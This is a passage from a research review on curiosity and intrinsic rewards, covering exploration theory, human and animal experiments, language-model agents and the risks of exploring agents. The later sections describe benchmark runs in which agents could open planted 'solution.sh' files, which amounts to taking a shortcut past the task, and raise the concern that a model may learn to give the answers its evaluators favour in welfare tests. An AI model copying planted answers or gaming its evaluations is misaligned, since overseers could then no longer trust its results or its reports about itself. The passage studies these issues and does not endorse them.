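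Agents that pursued surprise, information gain and MOP ended up in different places, but the reward signals themselves were much harder to tell apart. When Gruaz and colleagues let an agent act at random and calculated all six rewards at every step, the correlations among these three were at least 0.87 during learning. All three are high for an untried action and low for a familiar one with a fixed result. They differ mainly on familiar actions with random results, which make up a small share of the steps until an agent starts to seek them out.

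### Can one history stand in for another?

Agents do not always maximise the reward their designers chose. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) reports that the APT agent scored lower than the other trained agents on every measure of exploration, including entropy (the variety of what it encountered). Such a result could mean that the reward was wrong, or that the agent never found the behaviour that would have earned it.

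In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) remove the uncertainty by assuming perfect optimisation. They calculate which policy earns the most intrinsic reward and ask how useful its history is. A history is the full record of the agent's actions and observations.

One test compares two policies, A and B, when the agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. A program receives A's history and generates a history that B might have had. The program can use random numbers, and A can run for longer than B, but the program isn't told which world is real. If the probabilities of the generated histories can match those of B's real histories as closely as desired in every possible world, A's experience can substitute for B's. If B's experience can't also substitute for A's, B is strictly dominated, and an agent following B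 has missed something that A would have revealed.

The error of such a substitution is the distance between the invented and real probabilities in the worst possible world, using the best possible program. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two sets of histories do not overlap.

### The alarm

In the main example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or will never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays blank. In play mode, the display shows a digit, which the agent controls by pressing one of two buttons, and a colour set by a fair coin toss. In both modes, every other observation reports whether the alarm is ringing. The display works in the same known way in every possible world, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

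A program can use an inspecting agent's history to simulate a playing agent's. It copies the alarm readings from that history, chooses button presses using the playing agent's rule, fills in the digits, and tosses its own coins to choose the colours.

The reverse is impossible. After 1,000 silent readings, the alarm may never ring, or it may ring at the next one. A playing agent's history has the same probability in both worlds, so the program must give the same answer, or the same mix of answers, about whether the alarm will ever ring. It will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later. The error is 1/2 for an agent that always plays and (1 − s)/2 for an agent that inspects with probability s.

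Agents that maximise three familiar kinds of reward nevertheless choose to play:

- **Counts.** Viteri and colleagues use a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often the agent has already seen an observation. After an inspection, almost every observation is the same blank or silent reading, so the bonus shrinks quickly. Over 100 steps, an inspecting agent collects at most about 20, while an agent that plays and keeps pressing one button collects about 30. The researchers prove that the best policy always plays if the agent adds up the bonus over 64 steps or more.
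- **Surprise.** The random colour brings one bit of surprise every time the display changes. The first observation is equally surprising in both modes, and the alarm readings are on average less surprising after an inspection because the agent already knows part of the answer. At the first alarm reading, the expected surprise is 0.81 bits for a playing agent and 0.5 for an inspecting one. Playing is therefore better for a surprise seeker at any discount factor between 0 and 1.
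- **Empowerment.** The two buttons let a playing agent choose the digit, which gives it one bit of influence at each display step. The agent has no influence over the alarm, so its average is half a bit per step. After an inspection, the average is zero.

The empowerment result has a different cause here than in Gruaz and colleagues' mazes, where agents underestimated their control over places they had not explored. In the alarm example, the calculation uses the true effects of each button, and the agent still plays because it values control over the display more than an answer.

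### Information gain and the discount factor

An agent that seeks information gain can choose correctly, depending on how it weighs later rewards. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a prior probability of one half that the alarm never rings. The other half is spread over possible delays, with each delay half as likely as the one before. The agent therefore starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

An inspecting agent gains 1 bit immediately and expects to gain another from later readings. A playing agent gains nothing at first, then learns from each silence or ring. If it could wait forever, it would also gain 2 bits. The difference is in the timing, which matters only if the agent discounts later rewards:

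| Discount factor | Expected return from inspecting | Expected return from playing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.68 bits | 1.27 bits |
| 0.99 | 1.96 bits | 1.91 bits |
| 1 (no discount) | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Inspection is better than play at every discount factor below 1 and for any fixed number of steps. With no discount and no time limit, the two tie, so a perfect maximiser of information gain could choose either.

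Whether the tie counts as a failure depends on whether the agent is judged by its average or worst case. After ten silent readings, a playing agent that trusts its prior puts the chance of a future ring at only 0.1%, so on average it has learned almost everything. Viteri and colleagues still assign it an error of 1/2 because they judge it by the worst world, in which the alarm is set to ring very late. Someone who accepts the prior could reasonably say that the playing agent loses time but very little knowledge.

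That defence doesn't work for every reward. In another example, the agent starts in one state and moves permanently to one of two others. A test sends it to the state that matches a hidden bit, while a random move sends it to either with equal probability. An agent rewarded for spreading its visits evenly over the states always moves at random, so it never learns the bit. With only two possible worlds, it does badly by the average standard as well. In a similar example, an agent that maximises MOP reads the hidden bit only a third of the time, because the random alternative earns extra reward for its unpredictable result.

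The alarm also shows a limit to mixing rewards. Information gain can favour inspection by at most 1 bit, while the count bonus favours play by about 10 over 100 steps, so an agent that weighted the two equally would play. Gruaz and colleagues' mixture worked well in mazes where reaching a rare state usually taught the agent something about the map. Their random room was only one part of the environment.

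### Learning three bits instead of four

Information gain is one of several ways to reward changes in belief. Viteri and colleagues compare four of them in a world with four hidden bits and 16 equally likely possibilities. The agent can choose FULL, which reveals all four bits at once, or PARTIAL, which reveals three bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The agent therefore learns more by choosing FULL.

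The Absolute reward adds up the sizes of all the changes in probability. Under FULL, the correct possibility rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 fall from 1/16 to 0, for a total change of 1.875. Under PARTIAL, the first bit doubles the probability of eight possibilities and removes the other eight, for a total change of 1. The agent also receives 1 for each of the next two bits, which brings its reward to 3. It receives more under PARTIAL than under FULL because many wrong possibilities become more likely before the agent rules them out, and both the rise and the fall add to the reward.

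The Hellinger reward, which sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities, has the same flaw. The Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the probabilities themselves, does not have this flaw, and neither does information gain.

| Reward for a change in belief | FULL | PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | **4 bits** | 3 bits |
| Brier | **0.94** | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | **1.76** |
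| Absolute | 1.88 | **3.00** |

These totals are undiscounted, but agents that maximise the Hellinger or Absolute reward choose PARTIAL at any discount factor from 0.9 upwards. Such an agent gets more reward by learning gradually, so an observer might think it enjoys doing so, but it never learns the fourth bit.

The ranking reverses in the alarm example, where the Hellinger and Absolute rewards lead the agent to inspect even without a discount, while information gain and Brier allow a tie. However, Viteri and colleagues prove that, without a discount, information gain and Brier always give a higher total reward to a policy that explores strictly better, provided the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each one some probability at the start. With finitely many worlds, a small average error limits the error in each world. If there are 16 equally likely worlds and the average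 error is 0.001, the error in the worst world is at most 0.016.

### A score that nobody can compute in general

Viteri and colleagues also propose a score that works for infinitely many worlds. It uses a list of experiments that the agent could have run from the start, detailed enough to approximate every finite one:

score = 1 − (weight 1 × error 1 + weight 2 × error 2 + …)

Each error measures how poorly the agent's history, however long, substitutes for one experiment on the list. The weights on these errors are positive and add up to 1. Any strict improvement in exploration lowers at least one error without raising any other, so it always raises the score.

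No program can calculate the score for every policy. For example, an agent might be able to press a button that reveals a hidden bit. At each step it runs some computer program a little further, and it presses the button only if the program has stopped. The agent learns the bit, and gets a higher score, only if the program eventually stops. Anyone who could calculate the score accurately enough could tell whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The calculation may still be practical for restricted sets of policies.

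A high score may also be impossible to achieve. If an agent can read only one of two hidden bits before the environment stops providing information, no single policy can substitute for both reading the first bit and reading the second, and the weights only determine which loss counts more.

Viteri and colleagues tested simplified versions of the score in 22 small classes of four or eight possible worlds. They calculated the best policies directly, so no agent had to learn from experience. In one test, each agent had five steps, and its history had to stand in for six fixed three-step policies with an error of at most 0.02.

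| What the agent maximised | Classes in which it reproduced all six policies |
|---|---|
| Simplified score (average error) | 14 of 22 |
| Brier reward | 10 of 22 |
| Information gain | 8 of 22 |
| Count bonus | 5 of 22 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 4 of 22 |

The advantage of the simplified score was not consistent. With four steps instead of five, the Brier agent succeeded in six classes and the agent using the average-error score in four. In an earlier ten-class benchmark, which used a different version of the score and a different measure of success, the score tied with the Brier reward in five classes and lost to it in five. The researchers designed parts of the 22-class analysis after looking at the cases, and they do not claim that their score is generally better in practice.

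The alarm and four-bit examples are proofs, so they don't have this weakness, but they describe agents that optimise perfectly in very small worlds. They also make the first choice permanent. An agent that could inspect the machine later might find the answer through a random action, even if its reward gave it no reason to look.

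## What choices reveal about an agent's curiosity and preferences

An observer who saw that agent inspect the machine would probably call the agent curious, even though it had acted at random. In the alarm example, the reward was known and the behaviour was calculated from it. Anyone who studies a person, an animal or a language model has to infer the reward or rule from the behaviour.

Several explanations usually fit an agent's choices, because each choice depends on the rewards the agent seeks, its beliefs about its options, and the selection rule that turns both into an action. A difference in one can cancel out a difference in another. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 3 for a success and expects to succeed half the time gives an option a learned value of 1.5. So does an agent that gets a reward of 2 and expects to succeed three quarters of the time. As long as these numbers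 stay the same, an observer can't tell the two agents apart from their choices. Different selection rules can also lead to the same choice. In the four-button example, an agent that seeks novelty and one that seeks information gain would both press the untried button first.

### Working backwards from choices

Inverse planning is a common way to approach this problem. The observer lists possible explanations, each a combination of goals, beliefs and a selection rule, and calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each one. Bayes' rule then gives:

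probability of an explanation, given the choices ∝ probability of the choices under that explanation × probability of the explanation beforehand

Most versions assume that the agent chooses by softmax, so that one odd choice doesn't rule out an explanation.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms. If it seeks novelty, it should pick the left room 80% of the time, and if it seeks learning progress, 60% of the time. It picks the left room in eight of ten choices. This record is (0.8/0.6)⁸ × (0.2/0.4)² ≈ 2.5 times as probable under novelty, so an observer who began with even odds should now give novelty a probability of 71%. After 40 choices in the same proportions, the figure would be 97%. But if both explanations predicted 80%, the odds would still be even after a million choices. More data help only if the experiment is designed so that the explanations make different predictions.

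Model comparison applies the same idea to rules with unknown settings, such as a softmax temperature. Researchers write each candidate rule as a formula and find the settings that make a person's choices most probable. Because a formula with more settings can fit better by chance, researchers either penalise extra settings or test the formula on choices they didn't use to fit it.

Researchers commonly run two further checks. In model recovery, they simulate agents that follow each candidate rule and check that their method identifies the right one. They can also simulate the winning rule and compare its behaviour with the real data. Neither check can reveal a rule outside the candidates, because one candidate will rank first even if all of them are wrong.

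### Learning progress in people

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied 382 people who each played 250 turns of an online game. On each turn, the player picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a monster from that family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the answer depended on the only feature that varied. In the next, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the hardest learnable family, two varied and both mattered. In the last family, the answer was random. The researchers told about half the players to learn as much as possible about all four families before a test, and let the rest choose as they liked.

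Players preparing for the test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, compared with 23% for the other players. Those preparing for the test probably kept returning to the family where they made the most mistakes, though the figures alone could also suggest that the prospect of a test makes people more inclined to gamble.

To look for the rule behind the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score:

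score = a × recent success rate + b × recent learning progress

The success rate covered the last 15 guesses, and progress was the change between the earlier and later part of them. The researchers assumed softmax choice and fitted the weights a and b for each player. They compared formulas by the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the player's choices, so lower scores are better. Random choice scores 693, and the formula with both terms averaged 492. That formula gave each actual choice a typical probability of about 38%, compared with 25% for random choice. It also beat the formulas with only one term for more than 70% of players.

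On average, a, the weight on success rate, was negative for players preparing for the test, who leaned towards families with low success rates, and positive for the others. The weight on progress was about the same in both groups. This is better evidence for two separate influences than the fit alone, because changing the instructions changed only one of the weights.

Of the players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates, partly because the second group spent more time on the random family. This doesn't prove that following progress made people learn more, since people who learn quickly also have more progress to follow.

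Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main formula because it would have made the explanation circular. In this game, a family's familiarity depends only on how often the player has picked it, so a familiarity term would predict that a player who keeps picking one family will pick it again, without explaining why. When the researchers added such a term, both original weights still mattered.

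*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) found a role for novelty by separating two decisions. In the study's game, 55 students guessed where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They earned nothing for correct guesses and could switch between three characters at any time. One character's position varied widely around a stable centre, another stayed close to a centre that often jumped, and the third was in between.

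Learning progress predicted when people left a character. A one-standard-deviation increase in progress lowered the rate of leaving by about 12%, while novelty had no clear effect. When people chose the next character, novelty mattered more than expected progress. A one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for the same advantage in expected progress. Novelty's influence faded during the game. If researchers had analyzed leaving and choosing together, they could easily have attributed both decisions to one rule.

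However, the two studies measure progress differently. Ten and colleagues used the change in success rate over 15 guesses, whereas Poli and colleagues subtracted the error on the current guess from the error on the previous one. *The Curious U* (2025) notes that the theory has no standard formula for learning progress and that several mechanisms could count as progress-based. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, favour using the size of the change in either direction, as in the CURIOUS robot, which practised skills it was forgetting. If someone's guesses are getting worse, their formula predicts that the person will stay, while Poli and colleagues' formula predicts that the person will leave. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to tell the versions apart.

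### People who kept exploring a random region

The random monster family was a single option that soon became familiar. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger distraction. Its 57 participants moved through 58 locations, each shown as an image, by pressing one of three disks. Six locations formed a path to a goal and two were traps. The other 50 formed a random region that people could enter from the path. There, two disks led to another random location in the region, and the third led back to the path.

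Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers made two of them almost impossible to reach. Everyone found the same goal, and its value varied from person to person. People who found the 2-franc goal therefore had a reason to keep searching, while people who found the 4-franc goal did not.

The random region separates information gain from novelty and surprise, which would otherwise all lead a person away from the traps and towards the goal. In that region, information gain should fade but surprise should persist, as in the noisy-TV problem. Novelty should persist too, because each of the 50 images stays fairly rare.

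People who had found the 2-franc goal searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second and kept returning to the random region. Some who had found the 4-franc goal went back there too. Of the 57, 30 could later reconstruct the whole path from the traps to the last location before the goal, so being lost doesn't fully explain why people returned.

The researchers compared four learning programs that differed only in their intrinsic reward. The program rewarded for novelty explained participants' choices best, followed by the one rewarded for information gain. The novelty program predicted more than 40% of individual actions in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Model recovery, which tests whether the analysis can identify the program that generated simulated choices, worked with about as many simulated participants as real ones. Simulations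 of the novelty program came closest to the human data on 43 summary statistics.

Modirshanechi and colleagues present their program, which has about 30 adjustable settings, as a summary of behaviour and don't claim to have found the true mental process. The path to the goal was a single line, a layout in which Gruaz and colleagues found that novelty works well. People might explore differently in a branching environment.

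Many players in the monster game were also drawn to the random family, especially those who expected a test. Players who followed progress spent less time on it, which seems to conflict with this result, but the random family offered little new after the first few turns, while the random region kept showing rarely seen images and might have hidden a better goal. The two research groups tested different lists of rules, so each found only the best explanation on its own list.

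### Simulated fish and flies

With animals, researchers can compare a candidate rule with brain activity as well as behaviour. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, did this for larval zebrafish. The fish normally swim to hold their place in a current, judging their movement by what they see. When experimenters hold a fish's head still and keep the scene moving whatever the fish does, it alternates between swimming and giving up.

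Simulated fish trained on four standard intrinsic rewards (prediction error, random network distillation, disagreement and γ-progress) didn't behave like this. They ended up either swimming all the time or staying still. Keller and colleagues then designed a reward based on two world models. One learned how swimming works in normal conditions and then stopped changing, while the other kept learning in the new conditions. Their predictions differ when the fish swims, because the scene no longer responds to its movement, and agree when it rests. The agent is rewarded when this difference departs from its recent average in either direction, so it gains by switching between swimming and resting. With this reward, the simulated fish kept alternating.

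The match in behaviour is weak evidence that real fish use such a reward, because the researchers chose its form to encourage switching. The brain recordings are a more independent test. The researchers paired each recorded cell with the artificial unit whose activity resembled it most. The new agent's units matched the fish's cells nearly as well as one fish's cells matched another's, and clearly better than the other agents' units did. This comparison covered only the moments around a switch, so the reward may not explain anything else that zebrafish do.

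The 2026 fruit-fly study *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, which shares its main title with an earlier version of the zebrafish paper, tested more candidate rewards. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues trained simulated flies with 20 intrinsic rewards and gave them all the same body, network design and seven basic movements. They compared the results with recordings from nine real flies, which walked on a ball in darkness with their heads fixed. Activity in one region of a fly's brain weakly predicts whether it will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

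The researchers ruled out nine of the 20 rewards from behaviour alone, because the agents with those rewards never turned or turned in only one direction. For the others, they tried to predict the agent's next turn from its internal activity and, separately, from its earlier movement. The table gives the prediction accuracy for the flies and the two agents closest to them. Guessing would score 50%.

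| | Prediction from internal activity | Prediction from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Diversity Is All You Need | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

The researchers judged Diversity Is All You Need, which rewards an agent for learning distinguishable skills, the best overall match to the flies. Its internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as its movement did, the same ratio as in the flies. Its skills also varied in how strongly they favoured left or right turns, much as individual flies do. But with Never Give Up, the accuracy of predictions from internal activity was much closer to that in the flies, so the ranking depends on which features the researchers compare. An agent trained on another reward, MAX, made turns that were 92% predictable from its earlier movement, far more predictable than a fly's. Brain recordings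 can eliminate selection rules that are consistent with behaviour, but researchers must still decide what counts as a good match.

### Language models that pass over a finished solution

Researchers can also place something in an agent's environment that a curious agent should look at. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions in plain view in three sets of tasks: Terminal-Bench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) and AppWorld (everyday jobs, such as managing email, done through simulated apps). For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command whose description said that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

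A solution counted as discovered when it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used when the agent issued any command that named it. The ranges below cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Task set | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
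| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The solution raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld, where the model almost never called the command. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant.

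The conclusion is too strong for Terminal-Bench. GLM-4.7 and the trained Command A used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they saw it. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt also helped these agents by instructing them to investigate every file they found. With a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs instead of 37%.

Higher reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use a solution it had seen on Terminal-Bench. It did so 18% of the time at low effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, its use of the command stayed close to zero at every level.

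Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, adding a file editor to the basic command line lowered gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs in one agent program, and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around. But the editor raised the success rate in both programs, in one of them from 12% to 49%, so an agent can become less curious by this measure while solving more tasks.

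To study the effect of narrow training, the researchers trained copies of Command A either on AppWorld tasks or on a broader mix of tasks resembling Terminal-Bench. When the solution command was available on AppWorld, the narrowly trained copies used it in 3.7% of runs and the broadly trained copies in 6.3%. Without the command, the narrow copies succeeded more often on a single attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but less often when given ten attempts (62.0% against 64.3%). The latter difference is small, and one broadly trained copy did no better than the weakest narrow ones.

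On Terminal-Bench, the narrow copies used the solution in 41% of runs and the broad copies in 50%. But the narrow copies had also seen the solution less often. Once they had seen it, both groups used it about 63% of the time. On this benchmark, the training seems to have affected how widely the agents looked around, but not whether they used what they found.

### Curiosity, or caution about cheating?

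An agent might leave a finished solution alone because using it would be cheating, not because it lacks curiosity. Many people taking an exam would do the same if they found the answers on the desk.

Engländer and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the agents suspected a trap. A language model read each agent's written reasoning for the three turns after the agent saw the solution, then sorted the runs in which the agent didn't use the solution into five categories. It found no case of suspicion. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in its reasoning in 50% of these runs, and mentioned it without planning to look at it in 45%. On SWE-Bench, the solution went unmentioned in more than 96% of such runs.

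No category covered agents that considered the solution cheating. The closest, a stated preference for their own approach, accounted for 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Agents therefore probably rarely stated such scruples, but they may not write down everything that influences their choices.

Changing the file's name gives better evidence. When the researchers called the file "README.md", a common name for instructions, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost the same rate as for "solution.sh". An agent can't tell that a README contains the answer until it opens the file, and opening it counts as use. Reluctance to cheat is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap on Terminal-Bench.

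The evidence is weaker for AppWorld, where the command's description openly mentioned the solution and the agents used it least. GLM-4.7's reasoning hardly ever mentioned the command, which suggests inattention, but the researchers didn't disguise it as they had the file. Other results fit both explanations. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b found and ran the solution file in 95% of runs when a prompt told it to, but that instruction also gave it permission.

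The measure adds to the difficulty because it doesn't distinguish reading a solution from copying it. An agent that opened the file, recognised the answer and then solved the task itself would have shown both curiosity and scruples. A clearer experiment would record reading and copying separately and tell only some of the agents that they may use anything they find. It could also plant a helpful clue that isn't a finished answer. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

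### Five conditions for a curious agent

Raising gpt-oss-120b's sampling temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed how often the model used the planted solution. This fits the argument by Amayuelas and colleagues that varied sampling is not curiosity. They propose five conditions for calling a language-model agent curious, with a behavioural test for each of the first four.

| Condition | Proposed test |
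|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
| Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the task | Show it a set of observations and check that its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that didn't see them |
| It chooses actions for what they will teach it | Offer actions of similar value for the task and check that it picks the more informative one, but stops doing so when researchers remove its intrinsic reward |
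| It keeps what it has learned after the observations leave its context | Clear the context and check that its predictions stay accurate, then clear its stored memory too and check that they get worse |
| It decides for itself what to investigate | None proposed |

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject someone else has set. The fifth condition applies to open-ended curiosity, in which the agent also finds its own questions.

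Many methods with "curiosity" in their name fail these conditions. For example, the perplexity bonus in Dai and colleagues' CDE measures how improbable an answer is under the model that wrote it, and involves no prediction about an environment. The agent Voyager retains what it learns by storing programs it has written and reusing them later, but it doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues do accept WorldLLM as an example that meets the first four conditions, since its explorer gathered evidence for written hypotheses about a text game.

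The main objection comes from in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it reads new observations. Some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian updating, which looks much like learning from the environment. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that in-context learning can satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions and doesn't retain the improvement.

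The argument about how an agent chooses its actions is the stronger of the two, since Elmoznino and colleagues had to train a separate policy to make a model's in-context learning guide its choice of experiments. Whether curiosity also requires retaining the result is more debatable. Someone who gets up at night to find out what made a noise is curious even if they have forgotten about it by morning. An agent could likewise investigate something during a single task, and it seems odd to deny that it was curious just because its context was later cleared.

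The test for choosing informative actions is also hard to apply to an ordinary language model. Researchers can remove the novelty bonus from a game-playing agent, but a language model may have no separate intrinsic reward to remove. For such systems, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend saying that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which leaves open whether they have it. They cite the planted solutions as evidence that agents don't measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. But Engländer and colleagues recorded only what the agents did, and an agent could learn what a command does without using it.

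### Which tasks a language model chooses

The most direct way to look for a model's preferences is to let it choose its own tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B file tools and a long-term memory, and told it to set its own tasks. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs to detect square numbers.

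Nachkov and colleagues point out that arithmetic exercises are common in training data, so the model's choice of them may not show that it likes arithmetic. The model also repeated tasks when it had failed to record doing them, and it explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to. The study was small and descriptive, but it shows how habit, a gap in memory or a prompt can produce an apparent preference.

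Developers have begun to test task choice more systematically. Anthropic included such a test in the model welfare section of its system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the results, the test offered models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. Across all the models tested, ratings of a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted choices. Of these models, Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that allow more independent exploration. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, so these results describe an earlier generation.

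None of these predictors is the model's own estimate of its chance of success, so the correlations can't separate liking a task from expecting to succeed at it. Difficulty is the closest, but a task that a rater considers hard may be easy for the model. A tendency to choose difficult tasks is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the model picks whatever it is most likely to complete, but it doesn't exclude a rule that favours middling difficulty. One such rule scores each task by p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. If a model completes 99% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones, the score is 0.01 for the easy tasks and 0.21 for the hard ones, so a model that followed this rule would choose the hard tasks without liking anything else about them.

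Researchers could test whether expected success explains a model's choices by matching tasks on the model's own estimates of success. Suppose a model chooses debugging over poetry in 80% of pairs, and estimates that it will succeed at 95% of the debugging tasks and 60% of the poems. The researchers could replace the debugging tasks with harder ones that also have an estimated success rate of 60%. If the model then chose each kind equally often, expected success would be the likely explanation. If it still chose debugging 80% of the time, something else about debugging would have to explain the choice. The researchers would need to ask for the model's estimates before it chose, because those estimates affect its choices even when they are wrong. They could also keep the tasks the same and change the estimates, for example by showing the model a record of earlier failures.

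Even a well-matched test has a weakness if the model has learned which answers evaluators favour. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this problem in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) about Anthropic's welfare findings for that model, which rested on metrics and answers to test questions. Mowshowitz thought Opus 5 had become better at giving the right answers. A model trained to be helpful and harmless might choose helpful and harmless tasks because it values them, or because such choices earned reward in training. If training shaped everything the model values, it isn't obvious what observation would distinguish these explanations.

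## Risks created by each selection rule

A selection rule can cause harm whether or not the agent has real preferences. The count-based agent in the four-button example presses an untried button because its count is zero, and it would do the same if the button started a fire. Most experiments on curious agents take place in games or simulators, where the agent starts again after a fatal mistake, so researchers have measured few of the serious risks directly. The case for the other risks depends on proofs and arguments, often about idealised agents that no computer could run.

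### Lava and ice

In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu counted how often exploring agents died. Each agent started in a walled corner of a grid and had to leave through a gap between walls and lava. It could then reach a larger area by a short path over ice, where its moves had random results, or by a longer path over solid floor. Touching lava ended the episode. The agents took 10,000 steps with only an intrinsic reward and recorded how often each action led to each state. The researchers ran each version five times.

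Agents that sought information gain explored most thoroughly, but they often died because they kept studying the ice and slid into the lava. In theory, an agent should lose interest in the ice once it has learned the odds of slipping, but learning those odds takes many trials. If each crossing carried a 2% risk of ending in lava, an agent would have a 64% chance of dying within 50 crossings.

Novelty seekers explored less thoroughly, and they counted visits without regard to whether a square was floor, ice or lava. Empowerment seekers avoided death entirely by staying where they started. An agent that sought both information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it had little control there. It made more discoveries per death than an agent that sought information gain alone.

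The researchers also ran DreamerV3 agents on images of the grid for a million steps. Agents seeking empowerment now explored the whole starting room but still never got past the gap, and combining the two rewards helped less than before. All these agents could learn from a death because they restarted afterwards, which a robot in a real fire could not do.

### Why a thorough explorer ends up destroyed

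Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores thoroughly enough will get itself destroyed if its environment keeps making that possible. Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal: in every environment a computer program could generate, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value still achievable, with probability 1. Value here is a weighted average of future rewards, from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because it only has to do as well as possible from inside the trap. The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a way of behaving whose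 value approaches 1.

Under these assumptions, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with even a small fixed probability. The proof works like this:

1. Suppose the agent keeps meeting some situation but tries a certain action there only ten times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh try, then gives maximal reward forever.
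3. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so both environments look the same to it and it acts the same way in both.
4. In the imagined environment, the agent keeps missing a maximal reward that one more try would bring. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.
5. The same argument works for any number of tries, so the agent must try the action infinitely often. It also extends, one step at a time, to any finite sequence of actions that a program can specify.
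6. If one such sequence destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N, which falls towards zero.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and at most a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The fourth step depends on the "no heaven" assumption because an agent that already had near-maximal reward would lose almost nothing by skipping the eleventh try.

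One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer get into a fatal situation. They acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself but has lost no ability.

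The theorem's main limitation is the guarantee it requires, since few agents are optimal in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues discuss three theoretical agents that have some form of this guarantee. One uses Thompson sampling and the other two explore for information gain. (A similar theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.)

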